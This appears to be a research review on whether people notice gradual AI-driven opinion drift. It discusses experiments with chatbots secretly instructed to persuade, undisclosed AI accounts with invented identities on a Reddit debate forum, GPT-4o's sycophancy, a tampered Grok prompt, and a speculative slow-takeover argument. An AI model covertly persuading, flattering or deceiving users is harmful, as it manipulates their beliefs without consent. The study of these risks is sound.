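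People are more likely to notice a change to an answer they hold strongly. In the online experiment in Argentina, they caught about a quarter of the changes to their weakly held answers, and the rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for their most strongly held ones. Government supporters were better at catching changes to answers about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, while opponents were better at catching changes about corruption. General political engagement helped less. Hall and colleagues found that people who called themselves engaged or certain missed as many changes as everyone else, and engagement did not predict corrections in Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment either. People who did well on a short test of analytical reasoning corrected more changes.

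Besides strength, the size of the change may help explain why some people noticed it. The Argentine website always moved a falsified answer to 40 or 60 on the 100-point scale, so an answer of 95 dropped by 55 points, while an answer of 55 dropped by only 15. Hall and colleagues, however, found no difference in size between the changes people caught and the ones they missed.

The two explanations differ on how well strong convictions would resist slow influence. If the strength of a conviction protects it, an AI system could shift people's opinions on side issues but would have trouble changing their central political beliefs. If people are instead reacting to the size of a change, even a strong conviction would have much less protection against a series of small ones.

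Memories of events can also be distorted. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping, then falsified three of their written answers about it. Most people accepted at least some of the false answers, and most of those who did later remembered the film accordingly. But in another experiment the paper describes, people who were asked about rules they had broken in their own lives missed only about 10 per cent of the changes. Memories of one's own actions seem to be more reliable than memories of one's opinions. A woman who remembers marching against a policy has evidence of her old view even if she can't recall the view itself.

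#### Whether people really miss the swaps

Some people who don't report a swap may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports that participants' pupils dilated more on swapped trials whether or not they mentioned the swap, and it attributes their silence to a reluctance to report. In Argentina, people who accepted falsified answers were less confident in them, at 74 points out of 100 compared with 80 for genuine answers of similar strength. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

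Part of what looks like blindness is deference. A participant senses that something is off but decides that the competent researcher with the form is more likely to be right than she is. Politeness towards an experimenter is a less convincing explanation for opinions that were still different a week later, on a new paper questionnaire. Even so, the original estimates probably exaggerate how little people know about their own choices. If people defer to AI in the same way, they would be least likely to voice doubts about the systems they consider most competent.

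#### Two studies with AI

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses, the kind of judgement that developers use to train chatbots. On four of 20 trials, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to explain it. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. But they had no stake in the choice and had first seen the text moments earlier, so the result is not evidence about whether people would overlook a change in their own convictions.

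Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) did not deceive participants in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version from the person's rating, notes or paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23 per cent of the AI versions, mostly lightly, and in 63 per cent of cases they preferred the AI version to their own.

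Readers who did not know which was which judged the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Most writers had said they would not want AI to do this. When the researchers repeated the study with warnings, including one that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme, people did not edit more or change their preference.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people accept AI's distortions, and that people may accept some distortion in return for clearer prose. But the warnings show only that knowing about the general risk did not change people's behaviour. A writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still miss the exaggeration in a particular paragraph. The study also measured how writers came across to others, so it cannot show whether they later adopted the more extreme view.

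### Comparing with a baseline that moves

People who compare their present view only with recent ones would find drift hard to see even with a perfect memory. Suppose a man rates his support for a policy every week from 0 to 100. An outside influence raises his underlying view by 0.1 points a week, but his rating also varies at random with his mood and the news, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5 points.

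When he compares this week with last week, both ratings vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points, some 70 times the drift. His rating goes up in 50.6 per cent of weeks, compared with 50 per cent without any drift. Over two years, that amounts to less than one extra rise.

After 104 weeks, his underlying view has moved 10.4 points, or about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between two ratings. He can see this only if he wrote down the first rating. How much he can learn depends on what he compares:

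| Comparison | Expected change | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| This week with last week | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| This week with the average of the past year | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| First rating with the rating after 104 weeks | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| Average of the first ten ratings with average of the last ten | 9.5 | 2.2 |

In the second comparison, the baseline is the past year, which moves along with him. The expected gap is therefore 2.7 points after one year and still 2.7 points after ten, even though his view has moved 52 points by then. With a fixed baseline, the gap keeps growing.

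Even a written record is weak evidence if it has only two entries. Without any drift, two ratings would still differ by 10 points or more about one time in seven. Regular entries are far better because the random variation averages out. If he fitted a straight line to his weekly ratings, he could typically distinguish the upward trend from chance after about a year. A large panel of people could reveal the same drift sooner.

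The memory errors make the change even harder to notice. If his recollection of his first rating moves 80 per cent of the way to his present view, the 10.4-point change would seem to him like about 2 points, and he would remember having held almost the same view all along.

The numbers are illustrative. The drift would become noticeable earlier if the ratings varied less, and later if moods lasted for months, because such moods can look like a trend.

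#### Fish, weather and frozen lakes

Pauly (1995) argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, and so underestimates how much has disappeared. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) looked for it among 108 fishers of three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. When asked which species had once been abundant but were now depleted, the oldest fishers named five times as many as the youngest. The younger fishers had never seen the other species in abundance, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

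People's sense of what is normal also shifts within their lifetimes. Moore and colleagues (2019) analysed more than two billion Twitter posts to see when Americans talked about unusual temperatures. People soon stopped remarking on historically extreme temperatures if they had experienced them in recent years, and their sense of normal weather seemed to be based on the period from two to eight years before. But the mood of their posts was as negative as before, so they had stopped commenting on the temperatures without becoming comfortable with them.

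The analogy between ecological change and changing opinions is closest when the change spans generations. A person who has always asked an AI system what a new law means would not remember when people read newspapers to find out, and so would not notice a loss. But ecologists can consult catch records, thermometers and old photographs, which do not change with people's expectations. Records of opinion are poorer, and the same survey question can take on a different meaning as views change. For example, a rating of 50 for "moderate" regulation of AI may describe very different policies in 2026 and 2036.

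A slow change in one's own views is hard to notice partly because a small shift, such as a move from 48 to 52 on a scale, looks like noise. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed people the history of a town's winters either as temperatures or as a record of whether its lake had frozen. The same warming trend made a greater impression when shown as the lake record. The equivalent for opinions would be a yes-or-no record, such as whether a person would let an AI system decide her medical treatment. If her answer switched from no to yes, she would have a clear change to explain.

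### Small steps meet less resistance

Small changes may also escape notice because people do not object to them. According to Sherif and Hovland's social judgement theory (1961), people sort the positions they hear into ones they accept, ones they reject and ones they have no firm view on. Messages within the acceptable range seem closer to a person's own view than they are, while people dismiss messages far outside it, which seem more distant than they are.

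Hovland, Harvey and Sherif (1957) had people in Oklahoma, which still prohibited alcohol, listen to a moderate argument against prohibition. Listeners whose views were close to the speaker's tended to consider the talk fair, while those whose views were further away considered it biased. Whether a source seems slanted therefore depends partly on the listener's own views, and someone who has drifted towards a source's position will find it more balanced than she would have at the start.

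Suppose a woman at 20 on the scale accepts positions up to 10 points above her own. She would reject an AI system that argued for 70. She would find one that argued for 28 reasonable, and if her view then rose to 24, she would accept positions up to 34. Repeating this could in principle take her to 70 without any message seeming extreme to her. The theory does not guarantee this, because the small shifts might fade between messages or meet new resistance. Experiments are needed to test whether they add up.

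In the experiment on financial advice, the people who disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards it. A system that took only small steps, staying within what each person already found acceptable, might therefore be less persuasive, as the subtle shopping chatbot was.

### Gradual changes that people do notice

People can sometimes detect slow change without keeping a diary. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, tested whether people notice when a cause becomes more or less effective, as when an allergy medicine stops making someone drowsy. In the longer version of the experiment, participants used their mobile phones to learn about a cause and its effect through 24 events spread over days and weeks. People were able to notice that the relation had changed.

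Rottman and Zhang argue that to notice a change in how well a cause works, people need to remember individual events and have some sense of when they happened. According to one standard theory, people keep a running estimate of how well a cause works and update it after each event. According to another, they keep a count of how often the effect followed. Neither record could reveal a change, because a running estimate overwrites the past and a count does not separate early events from late ones.

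An opinion may be closer to the running estimate. If a woman's trust in an assistant rises a little with every useful answer, she ends up with a level of trust and few separate memories of having trusted it less. When a pill no longer works, she can recall dated, external events one by one. Participants in such an experiment also have a reason to track whether the pill works, whereas hardly anyone monitors their own opinion of, say, AI in the courts. The finding rules out the general claim that people cannot notice gradual change, but it suggests that they would notice a change in an assistant's behavior more easily than a change in themselves.

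A written record would show when a person held an opinion, provided that she wrote it herself. If she drafts her posts and letters with AI, her old texts may express stronger opinions than she held, as happened in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. She might then reread them, see that she had always sounded this sure, and conclude that her views had not changed. If she rated her opinion on a numerical scale before consulting any assistant, that record would be harder to distort.

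## Does slow, hidden persuasion work?

Unnoticed drift in opinion matters only if the small shifts add up. The earlier example of half a point a week assumed that every shift lasted. If shifts fade before new ones arrive, or if an AI system can't produce many of them without arousing suspicion, the total drift may be small.

### Eight weeks with a stealthy chatbot

The most direct test so far is a field experiment from November 2026. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After about four weeks, when people had got used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

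- The stealth group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The single-shot group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

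The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation. The chatbot had secret instructions to add a sentence or two making its case, at most once per conversation and only when there was a natural opening.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect is borderline. Its 95 per cent interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, and it counts as statistically significant because the researchers had registered a one-sided test. The single open conversation moved people 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. If people had voted on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open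 conversation by 21.

Weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign of the growth one would expect if small shifts were accumulating.

### How much persuasion people received

However, most of the stealth group saw hardly any persuasion. They had about 65 conversations each, and on average only 1.2 contained an argument for the side the chatbot was supposed to take. Fifty-six per cent of the group had no such conversation. The paper's main text gives a higher figure for exposure, 60 per cent, but that includes everyone who saw basic income mentioned, whichever side the chatbot took.

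Even this took some effort. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. People wrote something that could have led to basic income in about 18 conversations each, but the chatbot mentioned it in only 11 per cent of those. When it did, the sentences naming the policy came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

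The experiment therefore gives a good estimate of how little a company would achieve by adding one cautious instruction to a chatbot for two months. It is much weaker evidence about a person who hears the same argument every week for a year, because an average of 1.2 steps is too few to count as a drift.

Velez and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect on people who did encounter the argument. Among those who took the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of encountering it by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also compared people whose earlier chats suggested many openings for persuasion with people whose chats suggested few. The first group had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average and the second had 0.8, but the effect was no larger in the first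 group. With a difference of only about one conversation, the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a small gain from each additional conversation.

The timing of the survey favoured the open conversation. People in the single-shot group answered the survey immediately after that conversation, while people in the stealth group might have read their last argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of reading the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. These people were not randomly selected, so this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that the hidden arguments had some effect and that much of it soon wore off.

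The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later to measure how much of each effect lasted, but they did not run it because the first effect was so small. So nobody knows whether the open conversation's much larger effect would still have been larger after a month.

In a pilot on the same service, during the weeks before the main experiment, researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the other half, it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03, no longer distinguishable from zero, after nine weeks. The pilot was not preregistered, and it compared two chatbots instead of a chatbot and nothing. But it had five times the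 effect of the main experiment while hiding its aim just as carefully, which suggests that the main experiment's effect was smaller because people had too few conversations about the subject, not because the persuasion was hidden.

### What the participants noticed

At the end, the stealth group agreed slightly more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). Both differences were barely statistically significant. About half of the stealth group never encountered an argument, so the differences for those who did may have been around twice as large.

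The average doesn't show whether a small minority became quite suspicious or many people felt faintly uneasy. The survey had no question about what the chatbot was biased about, so we also can't tell whether anyone connected their suspicion with basic income. On the five levels of detection, some people noticed a slant, but there is no evidence that they noticed a shift in themselves or traced one to the chatbot.

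Participants may also have been more alert than ordinary users. They had agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive information, and they gave their opinion of basic income in a weekly survey. The survey could also have reduced the effect if people remembered their last answer and repeated it.

People in the stealth group said they were a little less willing to recommend the service or keep using it, which Velez and colleagues interpret as a commercial cost of hidden persuasion. But the group had so far sent as many messages as the others and trusted the chatbot just as much.

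### Four weeks of argument in Italy

A study in which people talked with AI far more about a single subject also found their opinions hard to change, but it has other weaknesses. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each had four conversations, a week apart, with one of four leading AI models of early 2025. Each person discussed either climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation in all four conversations. After each conversation they rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

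Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that people's opinions mostly stayed close to where they began. Those who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so. Reports of changed opinions varied more, and people with more trust in AI models reported more change.

The title overstates what the study could show. The models were instructed to point out fallacies in the person's reasoning, keep to about 100 words and not let the person change the subject, but not to argue for a side. The website also encouraged people to challenge what the AI wrote. The study had no control group, and the researchers took the first rating of conviction after the first conversation, so the baseline already includes any effect of that conversation.

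The question about changed opinions is also unreliable because people remember their old views poorly. Those who trust AI may have changed more, or they may just have been readier to say so. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 770 completed every session, as the study required, and those who disliked arguing with a machine had probably dropped out. Talk2AI did not test weekly persuasion. It is best read as evidence that weekly debate with an AI does not by itself weaken people's convictions within a month.

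### How much open persuasion achieves, and how much lasts

When people do talk to a chatbot that is trying to change their minds, it often succeeds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the leading models moved people's views by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the shift.

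Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective approach. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Support for a candidate is harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, describes election experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025) in which conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than the average political advertisement does. The commentary reports that about a third of this shift remained a month later. As Nature Asia (2025) points out, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the experiments did not test hidden persuasion.

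The study with the longest follow-up is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points and the AI by 12.9. None of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average. But after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

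| Experiment | Shift right after the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), political issues | About 9 to 12 points out of 100 for leading models | 36 to 42% after one month (GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues, candidates | 2 to 3 points out of 100 | About a third after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), political issues | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
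| Velez and colleagues, social media pilot | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks, 0.03 after nine |

The effects of human persuasion can also fade or last. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot arguing for more generous treatment of immigrants with a video of a human advocate. Both still had an effect after five weeks, with no detectable difference between them.

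### When small shifts add up

These follow-ups allow a rough calculation of what repeated persuasion might do. Suppose that one conversation a week moves a woman's view by half a point, and let f(k) be the fraction of that shift still there k weeks later. After n weeks her view has moved by

0.5 × [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(n − 1)] points.

If nothing fades, every f(k) is 1 and she moves 52 points in two years, as in the earlier example. If each shift fades at a constant rate and 40 per cent of it is left after a month, about 81 per cent survives from one week to the next. Her total change then levels off at 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.6 points, however long the persuasion continues.

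Real attitudes seem to fall between these cases. If a shift faded at a constant rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but about 15 per cent remained in the 2026 experiment. Perhaps most of a shift fades quickly and a small part stays. If 14 per cent of each shift were permanent, the woman would move about 5 points in the first year and 9 over two years, and would keep moving by nearly 4 points a year.

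The size of the lasting effect is very uncertain. The interval in the 2026 experiment runs from 3 to 26 per cent, and no one has shown that the effect is permanent. The calculation also assumes that the hundredth conversation works as well as the first. People might get tired of the argument, or each shift might make the next one easier, as social judgement theory would allow. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people dozens of persuasive conversations.

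Fading may matter less if users keep talking to the system. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes points out that a persuader needn't change someone's mind permanently in one go, as long as they come to trust the source and return to it before the effect wears off. On that account, even the 2.6-point plateau would last as long as they kept using the assistant.

### Do people resist sources they don't trust?

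Some researchers doubt that slow persuasion could change people's views much. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. In his account, if listeners had usually been worse off for listening, they would have stopped, and communication would have collapsed. So humans evolved epistemic vigilance, the capacity to check claims against what they already believe and to judge whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart. When a message fails these checks, people tend to keep their old view. As evidence, Mercier cites past propaganda and election campaigns, most of which changed few minds unless their message agreed with what people already thought.

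Barnes gives a similar, evolutionary reason for doubt. Our ancestors gained both from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so few easy tricks should be left to discover. She notes that only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. If brief exposure to the right message could convert people, more of them should have switched.

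The experiments on open persuasion challenge this view less directly than they might seem to. On Mercier's account, a good argument can succeed whoever makes it, because listeners can judge the reasons for themselves. That would explain the results of a study reported in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*. ChatGPT persuaded people whether they believed they were talking to an expert, to ChatGPT or to a layperson, and this belief did not seem to affect its success.

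People also judged the claims themselves badly, which is more awkward for Mercier's argument. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People judge whether a claim is plausible by comparing it with what they know, and few know enough about, say, immigration statistics to do that. The rest have to judge the source instead.

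#### Assistants as trusted sources

The argument about untrusted parties is harder to apply to an assistant, which can earn trust, as Barnes's assistant bot does. People whose vigilance was working properly would judge it a reliable source. Mercier's account predicts that people will resist strangers and known propagandists, but it gives less reason to expect them to resist an adviser with a long record of being right.

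So far there is little evidence that this kind of trust increases persuasion. In the eight-week experiment, trust in the chatbot rose slightly during the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The hidden persuasion had a larger estimated effect on people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the others), but the difference could easily be due to chance. A few weeks with a research team's chatbot are also a poor test of how trust would affect persuasion after years with an assistant that knows a person's family and finances.

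#### Contact time

Barnes's own reply to the evolutionary argument is that earlier attempts at persuasion had little time to work. A canvasser has a few minutes at the door, while an AI companion, like a spouse, could have years.

Studies disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a message it had written, while tailoring the arguments to the person added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. If the second result is right, AI mainly changes how much it costs to reach people.

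In the eight-week experiment, the stealth group spent plenty of time with the chatbot but seldom talked about anything relevant, which suggests that persuasion is now limited more by topic than by contact time. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude, showing that in one week of September 2026, 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting. If conversations on these broader topics were spread evenly, someone with ten conversations a week would have one roughly every fortnight. They are probably not spread evenly, and the people who raise politics most often tend to have the firmest views.

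#### A slight advantage

A third reply is that an AI system might not need extraordinary powers of persuasion. The LessWrong post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a debate with a friend who argued that nobody can take over a society the way a hacker takes over a computer, because people notice strange events and push back. The author answers that some human dictators took power anyway. An AI system could support many ambitious people at once, drop those who failed and focus on those who made progress.

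One commenter thought superhuman persuasion would arrive long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution had selected so strongly for persuasion in humans. In short written conversations, AI already persuades better than the best humans researchers have tested. Others objected that cult leaders rely on much more than words, and no experiment has compared AI with that kind of persuasion.

The post gives stronger support to the claim that small advantages can matter than to the claim of slow, unnoticed drift. Its AI system needs a few committed helpers, and a politician's rise to power is a public event. A small average shift matters in a different way, because a change of one percentage point would decide a close election and is far too small for voters to notice in themselves. But the eight-week experiment cannot establish even a shift that small, and a soft takeover would need much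 larger, lasting changes.

### What hiding costs

Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to make a chatbot persuade people unnoticed just by changing its instructions. To have more influence, the chatbot would have to raise its subject more often or argue harder, and either would make people suspicious.

Working slowly and quietly seems to have reduced the chatbot's influence and people's suspicion of it by similar proportions. The hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the open conversation's effect on people's attitudes, about a twelfth of its effect on whether they thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and about an eleventh of its effect on whether the chatbot felt biased. The estimate for attitudes is so uncertain that the real trade-off between influence and suspicion could have been considerably better or worse for the persuader.

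The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues help explain the loss of influence. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and wrote nearly 300 words at a time. When the researchers limited it to human speed and about 50 words per message, it made only 12 claims, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the debaters. A chatbot that slips in a sentence or two has to leave out most of the information that makes AI persuasive.

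Users may also dislike pushier answers. Velez and colleagues took 437 real opening messages from the stealth group, generated new replies under instructions to persuade openly, and had a program trained on human preferences score the new replies and the original stealthy ones. The stealthy reply scored higher in 67 per cent of cases, and in 80 per cent when the new reply brought up basic income. The scores are only a proxy for real users' opinions.

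There is good evidence of a trade-off between hiding an aim and persuading people when an assistant has to introduce the subject itself. When the user has already chosen the subject, hiding the aim weakens persuasion much less. The chatbot in the social media pilot never revealed its aim and still persuaded people. The biased writing assistants and the subtle shopping chatbot also influenced people who already had a topic to write about or a book to choose, although hiding reduced the shopping chatbot's effect by more than half.

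A company that wanted to exploit this would do better to wait for relevant questions than to steer conversations towards its cause. It could also train a model to persuade, which the eight-week experiment did not attempt. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 to 9 points by having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. No one has yet tested such a model on people who raise the subject themselves over many months and do not know that the model was trained to favour one side.

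## How have real cases of AI influence come to light?

Several cases of AI influencing real users have become public since 2025. They differ in who reported the influence, what revealed it and how long it took to discover.

### AI accounts on a debate forum

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on the forum, which had almost four million users, without telling anyone there.

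Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how language models wrote 16 possible replies to a post and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. An account posing as an ordinary user then posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. In one version, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

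The accounts also made up personal histories. One claimed to be a rape victim, and another claimed to be a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators estimated that the accounts posted about 1,700 comments in total. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts, and found that 43 per cent claimed some personal, social or professional identity.

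Two versions of the system earned a delta on 17 and 18 per cent of posts, and a third on 9 per cent. Direct replies from people earned a delta 3 per cent of the time. This comparison is rough. The researchers had answered 1,061 posts but left out more than half, which had since disappeared, and many of the human replies probably took far less effort.

Deltas are unusual evidence of whether people notice being persuaded, because the person who awards one says publicly that their view has changed and which comment changed it. These users had therefore noticed the shift and made a reasonable guess at its cause. They had not noticed that the commenter was a machine with an invented biography, or that a research team was using it to see whether it could change their minds.

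According to the draft, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. Some may have suspected it but kept quiet, because the forum's rules seem to have discouraged such accusations. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 did not stop people from discussing the fake accounts.

Reddit noticed more than its users did. In *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Ho (2025) reported that the researchers had tried to launch 34 accounts, and that Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, making them invisible to everyone else. The other 13 accounts carried on. The moderators say that Reddit removed accounts for breaking its terms of service, so it may have spotted signs of automation without realising that the accounts were part of a persuasion experiment.

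The researchers revealed the experiment themselves when they wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, a step in the plan that their university had approved. The CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, told users on 26 April, after filing a complaint with the university and waiting for its answer. By then the experiment was over, and five to six months had passed since the first comments. Somebody who wanted to manipulate the forum would not have told the moderators, and there is no sign that anyone else was close to discovering the experiment.

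Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI comments relied more on outside sources and claims to authority, and disagreed more sharply, than counter-arguments people had written on the same forum. An investigator could have found this pattern, but only by comparing many comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed started with a list of the AI accounts. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so a user would usually have seen one at a time, and a single combative, well-sourced reply would not seem unusual on a debate forum.

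### A chatbot that flattered everyone

On 24 April 2025, two days before the Reddit moderators' announcement, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model praised almost any idea a user had, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. Telling people what pleases them, whether or not it is true or good for them, is usually called sycophancy.

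The release took two days. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about what he called "a big story" (Willison, 2025).

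OpenAI's own tests had not stopped the release. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small share of users to compare it with the old one, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

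Users approved of the model in the trial but complained about it after the release. One likely reason is that the trial recorded measures such as ratings and usage, and someone who has just been told that her business plan is brilliant may well click the thumbs-up. After the release, people could also read the praise ChatGPT gave others, and flattery is much easier to recognise when it is aimed at someone else's bad idea. They could also compare the chatbot with the previous week's version.

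OpenAI believes the problem came from several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the company had introduced them one by one over a year, users would have learned little by comparing the chatbot with the previous week's version. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, which suggests that milder forms had worried some of them but had not led to a withdrawal.

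Users and OpenAI noticed the chatbot's flattery within days, soon enough to do something about it. They noticed a change in the chatbot's behaviour, but OpenAI's account doesn't cover whether it changed anyone's beliefs. That would be difficult to determine, because a model that agrees with everybody pushes people in different directions. Users can also stay attached to a system after they know how it influences them.

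### A chatbot that changed the subject

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users' questions in public on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white people in South Africa, whatever people had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

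xAI traced the cause in less than two days. On Thursday night it announced that somebody had changed Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each question, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday. The change instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that it had not authorised the change and that whoever made it had got around its review process. Gizmodo noted that it was still unclear who had done it.

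Of these cases, this one came closest to complete detection on the system's side, because the public saw the slant within hours and the company traced it to one edit at a known time. It is also the least threatening. The remarks had nothing to do with users' questions, so people noticed them and probably very few were persuaded. If Grok had given the same response only to people who asked about South Africa, each would have seen one answer on the right topic and might have taken it for an honest summary. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment on basic income was given similarly careful instructions, and its users became only slightly more suspicious than the control group.

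After the incident, xAI published Grok's prompts. The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for biased political answers in February. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for slanted instructions, but it would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, which came from training. To find a slant that comes from training, someone has to examine the model's answers, for example with the regular audits that *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes.

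### Convictions that change in private

The flattering ChatGPT and the off-topic Grok changed overnight for everyone, whereas clinical reports describe users who changed over many private conversations. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) review cases in which people developed or hardened fixed false beliefs during extended chatbot use, such as that they had a special mission or were living in a simulation. The researchers think these delusions are the extreme end of a range, and that "epistemic drift", a gradual shift in what feels true or plausible to someone who is not ill, is much more common.

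Morrin and colleagues describe one group among the people who come to health services or look for other help. In this group, drift goes along with growing preoccupation and slow changes in behaviour, "often first noticed by family or colleagues". The users themselves frequently report a sense of insight or revelation, so they may see no reason to raise the alarm.

People close to users have two advantages in noticing a change. They remember what the person was like before, and they can see behavior as well as opinions. In the reported cases, users often chatted at night and slept less as their convictions grew. A wife may notice that her husband is up chatting with the AI at three in the morning and talks about little else, well before either of them could say which of his beliefs have changed.

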